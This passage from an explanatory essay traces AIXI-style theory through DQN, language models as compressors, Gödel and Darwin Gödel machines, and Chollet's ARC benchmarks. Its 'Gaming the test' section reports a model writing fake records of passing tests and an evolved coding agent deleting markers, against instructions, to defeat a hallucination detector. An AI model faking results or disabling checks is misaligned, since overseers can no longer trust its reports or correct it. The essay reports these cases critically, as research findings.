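4. The program stores the screens, the action, the reward and the screens that followed in a memory that holds the most recent million frames.
5. It draws 32 of these memories at random and adjusts the weights to reduce the error on them.

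The error for one memory is

L = [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]²

where s is what the agent saw, a is the action it took, r is the reward, s′ is what it saw next, and γ is the discount rate, a number slightly below 1. The maximum is over the actions a′ available next. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the network gives moving left a value of 2. The move earns 1, and the best value on the next screen is 1.5. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, so training raises the estimate for moving left.

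Drawing old memories at random is called *experience replay*. Successive screens are nearly identical, and an agent that has started moving left sees mostly what happens on the left. If the network learned only from its latest screens, it could get stuck in a bad habit or become unstable. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that the agent's performance deteriorated severely without replay.

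The network had roughly 680,000 weights, and DeepMind used the same settings for all seven games, except that the agent chose an action on every third frame in Space Invaders instead of every fourth. At four-frame intervals, the game's blinking lasers were invisible to the agent. During training, the program counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1. This avoided the problem of games scoring on different scales, but the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones.

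| Game | Random play | Best earlier learning agent | DQN (2013) | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the expert on three games. It did worst in Seaquest, scoring 6 per cent of the expert's total, because collecting swimmers and surfacing before the air runs out takes long-term planning. The 2015 version beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of its 49 games, and on more than half it performed at over 75 per cent of a professional tester's level. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind the bricks. By 2020 a later program had succeeded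 on 57 games.

Each DQN network learned a single game and, as Plaat points out, could not play another well. This limit does not disqualify DQN under Legg and Hutter's measure. AIXI is a method of learning, so Genewein and colleagues argue that researchers should compare it with a network's design and training method, not with a trained network. DeepMind's method was general in this sense. But reward missed during learning also lowers an agent's score on the measure, and DQN trained for ten million frames on each game.

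### Where the parts came from

DQN's working parts came from other research, not from universal intelligence. Christopher Watkins had introduced Q-learning, the rule for updating the estimates, in 1989. Long-Ji Lin had used experience replay by 1993. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon had combined a neural network with a similar learning rule in the 1990s and played as well as the best human players. DeepMind took its code for running convolutions on graphics chips from the 2012 image classifier by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, and cropped the screens to squares only because that code required it. Kumaran and Hassabis also credited neuroscience, comparing experience replay to the way the brain's hippocampus reactivates recent experiences during rest.

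DQN also differs from AIXI in having no model of the game and doing no planning. A team that followed the theory closely would have built something more like MC-AIXI-CTW, whose developers did not expect it to cope with real images. Planning worked well on Atari games when the agent had a perfect model. Bellemare and colleagues let search programs look ahead by running the emulator, and these programs beat all the learning agents and simple agents on 49 of the 55 games, although they needed about 15 seconds to choose each action. The learning agents of 2012 had no way to learn a comparable model from the screen.

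Another body of theory, also about learning algorithms rather than intelligence, may have delayed DQN. In the 1990s researchers showed that Q-learning could diverge when combined with a neural network, meaning that its estimates could grow without limit. Most of the field then concentrated on linear methods, which add up weighted features of the screen and have better guarantees. Wierstra and Riedmiller's team had no guarantee for DQN, but they saw no divergence when they tried it.

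The linear methods had more potential than their early scores suggested. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) built linear features that imitated some of the assumptions in DQN's network. Their agent performed competitively with DQN, though they had been able to learn from DQN's design.

### Predicting text as universal prediction

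Some of DeepMind's researchers have since also used the theory to explain why large language models are so capable. A language model predicts the next piece of a text. Developers train it to reduce its *log-loss*, which is −log₂ p for each piece, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. The log-loss is 1 bit for a piece given a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits for one given 1/8.

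These bits correspond to the size of a compressed file. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with the word "AIXI" in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. The method, arithmetic coding, starts with the interval from 0 to 1. Their model gives A a probability of 0.45, which narrows the interval to between 0 and 0.45. It then gives I a probability of 0.6, which narrows it to between 0.09 and 0.36. After all four letters, seven bits are enough to identify the interval, while ordinary text storage uses 32. A recipient with the same model can reverse the process. Better predictions leave a wider final interval, which takes fewer bits to identify.

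Solomonoff's predictor is the ideal compressor in this sense. To encode data of any length, it needs at most ℓ bits more than any predicting program that is ℓ bits long. If language models compress more and more kinds of data well, they could be moving towards this ideal.

Delétang and colleagues tested the idea on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. They gave it a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small pieces of photographs and recorded speech, although it had trained primarily on text. The figures are compressed sizes as a percentage of the original:

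| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (made for sound) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small network trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla lower figures for images and speech, 43.4 and 16.4, but Chinchilla beats the specialised formats on either set of figures. The small network more than doubled the size of the image and sound files, so training a network to predict text does not by itself produce a general predictor. Chinchilla had far more weights and was trained on more varied text.

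These percentages leave out the size of the compressor. With Chinchilla's 140 gigabytes of weights included, each one-gigabyte file grows to about 140 times its original size. Solomonoff's theory penalises long programs, so by its standard Chinchilla would be a very poor explanation of one gigabyte of speech. A defender could count the short training program instead of the weights, and have the recipient repeat the training while decoding the file. Delétang and colleagues note that this gives better results for large networks, but it would have taken too much computation with their models.

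Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to train networks to approximate Solomonoff's predictor directly. Solomonoff's probabilities come from random programs, so a large enough network, trained perfectly on enough of their outputs, would match his predictor. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for 1,000 steps and kept up to 256 symbols of output. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, using 500,000 batches of 128 sequences. For comparison, they trained networks on two other sources of data.

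- *Context trees.* On sequences from randomly chosen context trees, the best possible predictor is context tree weighting, the method inside MC-AIXI-CTW. The largest Transformer, the kind of network used in most language models, matched it.
- *Random programs.* Larger networks predicted better. All the networks beat an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss, but the limit was loose.
- *New tasks.* Transformers trained on random programs became slightly more accurate on a set of 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings.
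- *Longer sequences.* On sequences four times as long as those in training, the Transformers that had matched context tree weighting failed. An older kind of network, the LSTM, coped best.

The context-tree result is impressive because networks trained by gradient descent predicted as well as a method that theorists had worked out by hand. The failure on longer sequences counts against calling the networks universal, since a predictor that had discovered the rule behind a sequence should still apply it after symbol 256. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee universality.

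Random programs also rarely produce anything resembling a task that people care about. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that language models have an advantage here because people wrote their training data. They prove that making some programs more likely than others still yields a universal predictor, provided that no program becomes impossible. Choosing the training data is, in effect, choosing a reference computer. The theory permits a huge range of choices without identifying the best one, while developers of language models put a great deal of work into this choice.

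The chapter *Solomonoff induction* (2026) challenges the method's use as an ideal for machine learning, drawing on an objection that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made to Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. For any computable predictor of bits, someone can write a second program that runs the predictor and always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, so the predictor is wrong every time. Therefore, no network, however large, can learn every computable pattern. Putnam's argument is sound, but such sequences are unlikely to appear in ordinary text, so it does little to explain how well or badly language models work.

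In 2006 Hutter launched a prize for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, arguing that programs that compress well also generalise well. Language models have since provided good support for this idea. But Claude Shannon had connected probability with code length in 1948, and engineers had long trained programs to predict words for speech recognition, so developers could arrive at the same training goal without Solomonoff or AIXI.

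### What Legg and Hutter concede

Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, acknowledge that universal AI theory is arguably not the main driver of modern AI, and that engineers may build practical superintelligence before anyone unites the theory with deep learning. This concession is more credible because researchers have little reason to play down a theory they spent decades on. They still think the theory gives some reason to expect current methods to go further. AIXI combines a universal predictor with planning, and developers are now adding search and planning to very large predictors. Genewein and colleagues leave open how closely the resulting systems match AIXI.

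They suggest that the theory may be like thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a recipe for a modern combustion engine. The comparison fairly describes how little AIXI contributed to DQN's design, but it overstates the theory's usefulness. Engineers can calculate Carnot's limit from two measured temperatures. The corresponding limit for Solomonoff's predictor depends on the Kolmogorov complexity of whatever produces the data. Nobody can compute that complexity for the internet, and it changes with the reference computer. Even Grau-Moya and colleagues, who had generated every program themselves, had to compare their networks with a loose substitute for the limit. Engineers therefore can't use the theory to find out how much better a language model could become.

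## The Gödel machine and its successor that tests instead of proving

AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, repeats the same enormous search however much it learns, because it cannot change its own search procedure. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose grant had paid for some of Hutter's work on AIXI, wanted a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) kept the aim of self-improvement but replaced the proofs with tests.

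### A machine that proves before it changes

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that share the computer's time. The solver interacts with the outside world and can use any ordinary method, such as reinforcement learning. The searcher looks for useful rewrites of the solver, itself, or both. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

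The searcher needs axioms, which are statements it can use in a proof without proving them first. They cover:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory;
- the machine's own starting software, which can contain its own description because a program can print its own text;
- the costs of computing and acting, and the inputs that count as reward;
- whatever the designer knows about the environment;
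- the goal, usually to maximise the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life;
- the standard rules of arithmetic, probability and logic.

The machine makes a rewrite once it has proved that

u(rewrite now) > u(carry on without it),

where u is the expected future reward. It doesn't have to calculate either side, only to prove which is larger. Suppose it has a billion steps left and one subroutine will use a tenth of them. A rewrite that takes a thousand steps and doubles the subroutine's speed would free about 50 million steps. If the axioms imply that the extra steps are worth more than the thousand spent, the machine can go ahead.

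Schmidhuber proved that any such rewrite is "globally optimal", provided that the axioms are consistent. The alternative, carrying on without it, includes every other rewrite that the searcher might find later, so a rewrite that beats carrying on also beats waiting for a better one. The comparison also counts the effects of all later rewrites that the present one makes possible. But a much better rewrite may exist that the searcher would take too long to find, and the theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite at all.

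The search itself takes a lot of computation. The first searcher tries short programs that write proofs. In phase *i*, it runs each program for up to 2^i × P steps, where P is 2^(−ℓ) for a program of ℓ bits. A 10-bit program gets one step in phase 10 and 1,024 steps in phase 20. Every program eventually gets enough time, but the method can be slower than running the right program directly by a factor of about 1/P, which is about 10³⁰ for a program of 100 bits. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can speed up its own searcher, but it still has to find the first such improvement with the slow one.

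### Why no practical version followed

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a Gödel machine has to pass over some good rewrites. Schmidhuber was not worried, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But people usually improve things without proof. Engineers try out changes that they can't prove helpful and keep the ones that work, and Schmidhuber had written programs that did the same. In the 1990s, he and his colleagues used a "success-story algorithm", which let a program modify itself and later undid any changes that had not led to faster reward. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory.

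His colleague Bas Steunebrink tried to build one. The two published *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* in 2011, and Steunebrink described his progress in a 2013 interview with MIRI, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. He had written a system that gave a running program about 50 million opportunities a second to inspect and change itself, and he considered that part of the problem solved. He was still working out how to describe the system's operation within the system itself. Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs, was a possible obstacle. Nobody knew how well automated theorem provers would work on a running program that contained the prover itself. Steunebrink was also pursuing a different approach, in which people would raise AI systems somewhat like children, testing and correcting them regularly.

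A more basic difficulty is finding suitable axioms. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a testing tool to a program that uses a language model. The tool might improve the model's output or make it worse, depending on the model's training and the task. Proving which would require axioms that imply how billions of weights will respond to the tool, and that would take a far better theory of deep learning than anyone has. A better theorem prover can't make up for missing facts about the model or the tasks people will give it, so the difficulty remains even though finding proofs has become much easier. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in the computer-checkable language Lean.

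### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves *coding agents*. Each consists of a language model and an ordinary Python program that gives the model instructions, shows it files and carries out the commands it requests. The system rewrites only the Python program and leaves the model's weights alone. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The system then repeats these steps:

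1. *Choose a parent from the archive.* The archive holds every earlier agent that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n), where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is its number of working offspring. An agent that solved 50 per cent and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that solved 40 per cent and has none gets 0.27, so the system is more likely to choose it.
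2. *Propose a change.* A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. *Edit the code.* The parent makes the change to a copy of its own program.
4. *Test the offspring.* The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough, it goes on to a larger set.
5. *Keep it if it can still edit code.* A lower score than its parent's does not disqualify it, since a later change may build on it.

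The archive and the selection rule come from research on evolution and open-ended search. Jeff Clune, who wrote *AI-GAs*, was one of the project's two senior researchers.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of repairs to real Python projects, and Polyglot consists of shorter exercises in several programming languages. The score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14 to 38 per cent on 50 Polyglot tasks. The best agents had acquired finer editing tools, made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best attempt. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose less, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Some drop is likely when researchers pick the best of many agents on a small set of tasks, because the winner was probably a little lucky. The SWE-bench score comes from tasks used in the search, so it may be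 too high for the same reason.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see whether they mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot, 50 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress. The evidence for *self*-improvement is weaker. When the original agent did all the editing, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. On Polyglot, the difference between 38 and 28 per cent is five tasks. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The full system also cost more, at about $22,000 for a SWE-bench run of about two weeks,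 compared with about $10,000 each for the versions with a fixed editor or no archive.

### Whether the improvements carried over

An improvement that works only on the benchmark is of little use, so Zhang and colleagues tried the best agents with other language models and on the other benchmark:

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | First agent (%) | Evolved agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
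| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini for the tests | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini for the tests | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini for the tests | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

The changes found on SWE-bench carried over well, but those found on Polyglot hardly helped the two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues count both sets of results as evidence of generality. A Gödel machine could have adopted the Polyglot changes only after proving that they would raise its reward over the rest of its life. If its language model were to change during that life, the proof would have had to cover the new model as well.

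Testing also requires repeatable trials. If a coding agent damages a copy of a project, the researchers can restore the files and start again. Schmidhuber had in mind a machine with a single life, which it would use up by trying out a lifelong plan. Such a machine has to reason about some choices in advance.

### Gaming the test

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a fake record showing that tests had passed when it had run none. In its post *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, the Japanese company that took part in the research, calls this reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues classify it as hallucination, which fits better, since nobody had rewarded the system for faking records.

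They then used the system to try to fix the problem, which led to a clear case of gaming. The agent's program inserted special markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call, and a detector lowered the agent's score. One agent reached 1.67 out of 2 through real improvements. Another got a perfect 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector had nothing to find. This happened even though the researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and gaming was more common when the code was visible. They caught this case by reading the archive's record of code changes.

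Requiring a proof would not have solved this problem. A Gödel machine whose axioms set the goal of maximising the detector's score could prove that removing the markers was an improvement. Schmidhuber's design lets the machine replace its goal only if the replacement is better by the standard of the current goal, which protects a badly written goal as firmly as a good one.

### Later versions

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, but a good programmer is not necessarily good at producing better programmers. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score was a poor guide to how much its descendants would improve. Their system, which Schmidhuber helped to develop, pools the results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose each agent takes 10 tests. One passes 6 and its two offspring pass 3 each, while another passes 4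 and its two offspring pass 6 and 8. The first family has passed 40 per cent and the second 60 per cent, so the system favours the second agent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine outperformed the Darwin Gödel Machine on both benchmarks with less computing time. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that one of the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agents, using GPT-5, scored 57.0 per cent on SWE-bench Lite, matching the best human-designed agents with officially checked results.

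Wang and colleagues also proved that a system that knew the true long-term value of each family could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. But the proof assumes that trials are repeatable, that only the final agent matters and that searching for proofs uses no resources. These assumptions remove much of what made Schmidhuber's problem hard. The real system also has only an estimate of each family's value, though the theory did suggest that this was the quantity to estimate.

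In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents edit the procedure that proposes improvements, which people had written for the Darwin machine and its agents could not change. The Darwin machine also relied on better programming skills helping agents edit their own code, whereas an agent that became better at writing poetry would not necessarily become better at rewriting itself. Hyperagents roughly matched the Darwin machine on Polyglot and also improved at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots. Some added a lasting memory and a way to track performance. The improvement procedures they developed on the paper-reviewing and robotics tasks also helped with grading mathematics. The researchers kept the language models and tests fixed, and they say that their results do not establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

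Other projects change the search in smaller ways. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents, which combine changes from different branches of the archive, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which an agent that reviews code evolves alongside the agents that write it. Live-SWE-Agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) includes in the same line of work, rewrites its tools while solving a task.

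In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to recover part of the lost guarantee. Their system accepts a change only when the test results are strong enough, and it limits the chance of ever accepting a change that does not help. With a limit of 5 per cent, for example, it could allow a 2.5 per cent risk of error on the first decision, 1.25 per cent on the second and so on, halving the risk each time so that the total never exceeds 5 per cent. Later changes therefore need stronger evidence, so the system may reject real improvements or need more testing. The guarantee applies only to the chosen measure of success, and the experiments so far have used numerical and synthetic problems.

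### What the two machines can't settle

In 2003 Schmidhuber already had a test-based method, but he had no language model that could read a failed attempt and write a sensible repair. The Darwin machine's success therefore does not show that he should have chosen testing then, because most of the machine's ability comes from its language model. Putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the unimproved first agent raised its score on the full Polyglot benchmark slightly more than evolving the agent for 80 rounds with o3-mini did.

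It is also unclear whether the newer system needed the older theory. It took its name and aim from the Gödel machine, but its components came from language models and research on evolution. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same modern language model. One would use it to search for proofs, and the other would use it to propose changes for testing. The proof-based system would still need axioms about how that model behaves.

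## Chollet's definition of intelligence and the ARC puzzles

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on test scores, which are useful only if they measure the right thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the Google researcher Chollet (2019) argued that most of the scores AI researchers cared about did not. Researchers compared programs with people at particular tasks, such as chess or video games, and treated a win as progress towards general intelligence. Chollet objected that developers can improve a system's skill at a known task without making it any better at learning new ones.

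### How to buy skill

One way to give a program skill is to build in the answer. If an engineer works out how to solve an IQ test puzzle and writes a program that follows the same steps, the program will solve it, but only the engineer has shown any intelligence. The other way is to give the program enough practice. Chollet imagines a program that stores every game situation it has met, along with a good move for each, and handles a new situation by playing the move stored for the most similar one. With unlimited practice data it could play any video game well, but it would be useless at a game it hadn't practiced.

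OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet thinks such victories impress us because we judge machines as we judge people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, using abilities that also work on other subjects. Allen Newell made a similar assumption in 1973, when he expected chess to involve planning, means-ends analysis and several kinds of learning. But researchers learned almost nothing about human thought from the way Deep Blue won.

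The argument is sound about what we can conclude from a score, but it does not show that a system trained on enormous amounts of data must generalise badly. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were much like his look-up program, but he accepted that later methods might do better.

### Efficiency at acquiring skills

Chollet's alternative is to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks nobody prepared them for, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. An adult is therefore not more intelligent than a child merely because the adult knows more. His formula, slightly simplified, is

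I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E)]

- The *scope* is the set of tasks to average over. Each has a value ω, which reflects how much people care about it, and a level of skill θ that counts as good enough.
- C is one possible course of training, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum includes only courses that end in success, so a system that learns a task half the time gets about half the credit.
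- GD, the *generalisation difficulty*, measures how far the test differs from the practice. Take the shortest program that does perfectly in practice, together with everything in the system at the start. GD is the share of a good solution that is still missing.
- P, the *prior knowledge*, is the share of the solution's information that the system contained before it began.
- E, the *experience*, is the relevant new information the system receives during training. If a slow learner has to see the same fact ten times, it counts again each time until the system absorbs it.

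Suppose the shortest good solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. Two systems both start with 200 bits of relevant information, so P is 0.2 for each. GD is 0.4 for both. The quick learner succeeds after receiving 600 bits of relevant information, while the slow one needs so much repetition that it receives 1,400. The quick learner's ratio is 0.4/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.5, and the slow learner's is 0.4/(0.2 + 1.4) = 0.25. A third system, whose designer built in the whole solution, has a GD of 0 and gets no credit.

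Dividing by prior knowledge causes a problem, because part of what a system starts with is its ability to learn. Chollet wants to discount knowledge about the world but not good learning strategies, and he admits that the boundary between them is partly subjective. The human sense of direction, for example, could count as either. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, one speaker doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

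### Where Chollet and Legg and Hutter disagree

Legg and Hutter's measure scores an agent by the reward it earns, regardless of how it acquired its ability. If a designer programmed an agent with good strategies for the thousand simplest environments, its universal intelligence would rise but its score on Chollet's formula would not, because the strategies would count as prior knowledge and leave the agent nothing to generalise.

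Chollet also rejects measuring all intelligence on one absolute scale. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, but no human body can survive on the surface of Venus or in most other places in the universe. Human minds are similarly specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map but bad at finding the longest one. Chollet therefore weights tasks by their value to people, whereas Legg and Hutter weight environments by their simplicity. With his weights, people who value different tasks will arrive at different rankings.

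The theories also differ in how they treat simplicity. Suppose a learner knows that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The short rule "positive numbers are true" fits both, but it fails if −0.1 turns out to be true. A longer program that copies the label of the nearest known number gets −0.1 right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future takes more than a compact description of the past. This is less of a problem for Solomonoff's predictor than it seems, because the predictor also keeps the longer programs.

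Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it and its values depend on the reference computer. Chollet hoped researchers would find a computable approximation, and in the meantime he offered a set of puzzles.

### From the formula to the puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later renamed ARC-AGI-1, contains 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives about three demonstration pairs of input and output grids, then a new input grid. The solver has to choose the size of the matching output grid and fill in every cell correctly within three attempts.

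In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red object moves towards a blue object until they touch. The original uses two-dimensional grids, but a single row of seven cells is enough to show how it works. R is a red cell, B is a blue cell and a dot is an empty one.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | R R · · · B B | · · · R R B B |
| Demonstration 2 | B B · · R R · | B B R R · · · |
| Test | · R · · · · B | ? |

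The first demonstration also fits the rule "move red three cells to the right". The second excludes that rule, because red moves two cells to the left. "Move red towards blue until they touch" fits both, so the answer is · · · · · R B. Nobody tells the solver that neighbouring cells of one colour form an object, that red is the one that moves, or that contact matters.

Chollet's theory shaped these details. To limit experience, he gave few demonstrations and tried to choose puzzles that would be hard to generate automatically. To keep generalisation difficult, he made every puzzle different and kept 200 of them secret, so developers could not solve them in advance and build in the answers. To make prior knowledge comparable, he left out language, arrows and pictures of familiar things. The puzzles draw only on *Core Knowledge*, the understanding of objects, goals, small numbers and basic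 geometry that some developmental psychologists think people are born with.

But an ARC score is the percentage of puzzles solved, which leaves out most of the formula. Chollet assigned no generalisation difficulty to individual puzzles. He assumed that solvers would start with only Core Knowledge, but had no way to measure what they actually knew. He fixed the number of demonstrations but could not control what else a developer might use for training. Every puzzle counts equally, and a nearly correct answer gets no credit. ARC therefore measures skill at unfamiliar grid puzzles, and gives some evidence of efficiency only as long as the puzzles stay unfamiliar.

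Chollet listed several of these weaknesses himself and added that nobody had shown whether success at ARC predicted success at anything else. He suggested a better format in which the solver could keep requesting new examples, and the score would depend on how much feedback it needed.

### The first two tests

Two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report. For years, machines scored far lower. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write essays and computer programs, solved about 5 per cent in 2024. The best score was 39 per cent in June 2024 and more than 40 per cent in July, according to a list of ARC Prize's announcements.

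In December 2024 the foundation announced a far better result from OpenAI's o3, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. o3 solved 75.7 per cent of a hidden set of puzzles within the foundation's spending limit, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. The foundation first estimated that the cheaper run cost roughly $20 a puzzle, compared with the $5 or so it had paid people, and later raised that estimate.

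ARC-AGI-2, launched in March 2025, kept the format but had harder puzzles. Between two and ten members of the public attempted each one, and at least two solved it. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that tracks the results, notes that no system on the early 2025 leaderboards scored above 5 per cent. By December the best contest entry had solved 24 per cent at $0.20 a puzzle. A system by the start-up Poetiq, built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had solved 54 per cent at about $30 a puzzle.

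The contest's target was a score of 85 per cent within fixed computing limits. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed it in December 2026 and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent. High scores no longer require large sums of money, since entrants had only twelve hours on four graphics processors to solve 240 puzzles, an average of 12 minutes of one processor's time per puzzle.

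### Unfamiliar games and two ways to play them

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games whose rules the player has to discover. It comes closer to Chollet's formula because the score depends on how many actions a player takes. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. An agent that needs many more actions than that gets a lower score, even if it finishes the level.

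The foundation's score of 100 per cent for people does not mean that a typical person finishes every game. Ten people attempted each game and at least two had to complete it, according to the foundation's technical report, as quoted on Elektrine. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent.

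Early models hardly scored at all. In May 2026 GPT-5.5 got 0.43 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 got 0.18, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The scores then rose quickly, as a selection from ARC Prize's *Results* shows:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
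| GPT-6 | September | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.9 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 |

Part of the jump from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 came from a change in the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced only a sixth as much text.

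ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. With the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The foundation's hidden set contained 55 games when ARC Prize tested an earlier model, which makes it possible to estimate the cost per game for GPT-6 Astra:

| Harness and reasoning setting | Score (%) | Cost of the run | Cost per game |
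|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, maximum | 62.7 | $26,098 | $475 |
| Standard, none | 35.2 | $49,791 | $905 |
| Adapter, maximum | 98.6 | $17,332 | $315 |
| Adapter, high | 99.9 | $18,817 | $342 |
| Adapter, none | 96.7 | $23,457 | $426 |

People were much cheaper. The foundation paid them about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison between 7.8 and 99.9 per cent uses scores from two different tests. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in two months, which is still a very large gain. ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a common basis for comparing companies' models, and believes that a future AGI should manage with it. That is reasonable for ranking models, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing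 them with people, since the human players could remember their earlier thinking after each move.

With the adapter and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games. Later models have also improved without the adapter. Faisal gives standard scores of 70.3 per cent for GPT-6.2 and 81.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

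### What solved the puzzles

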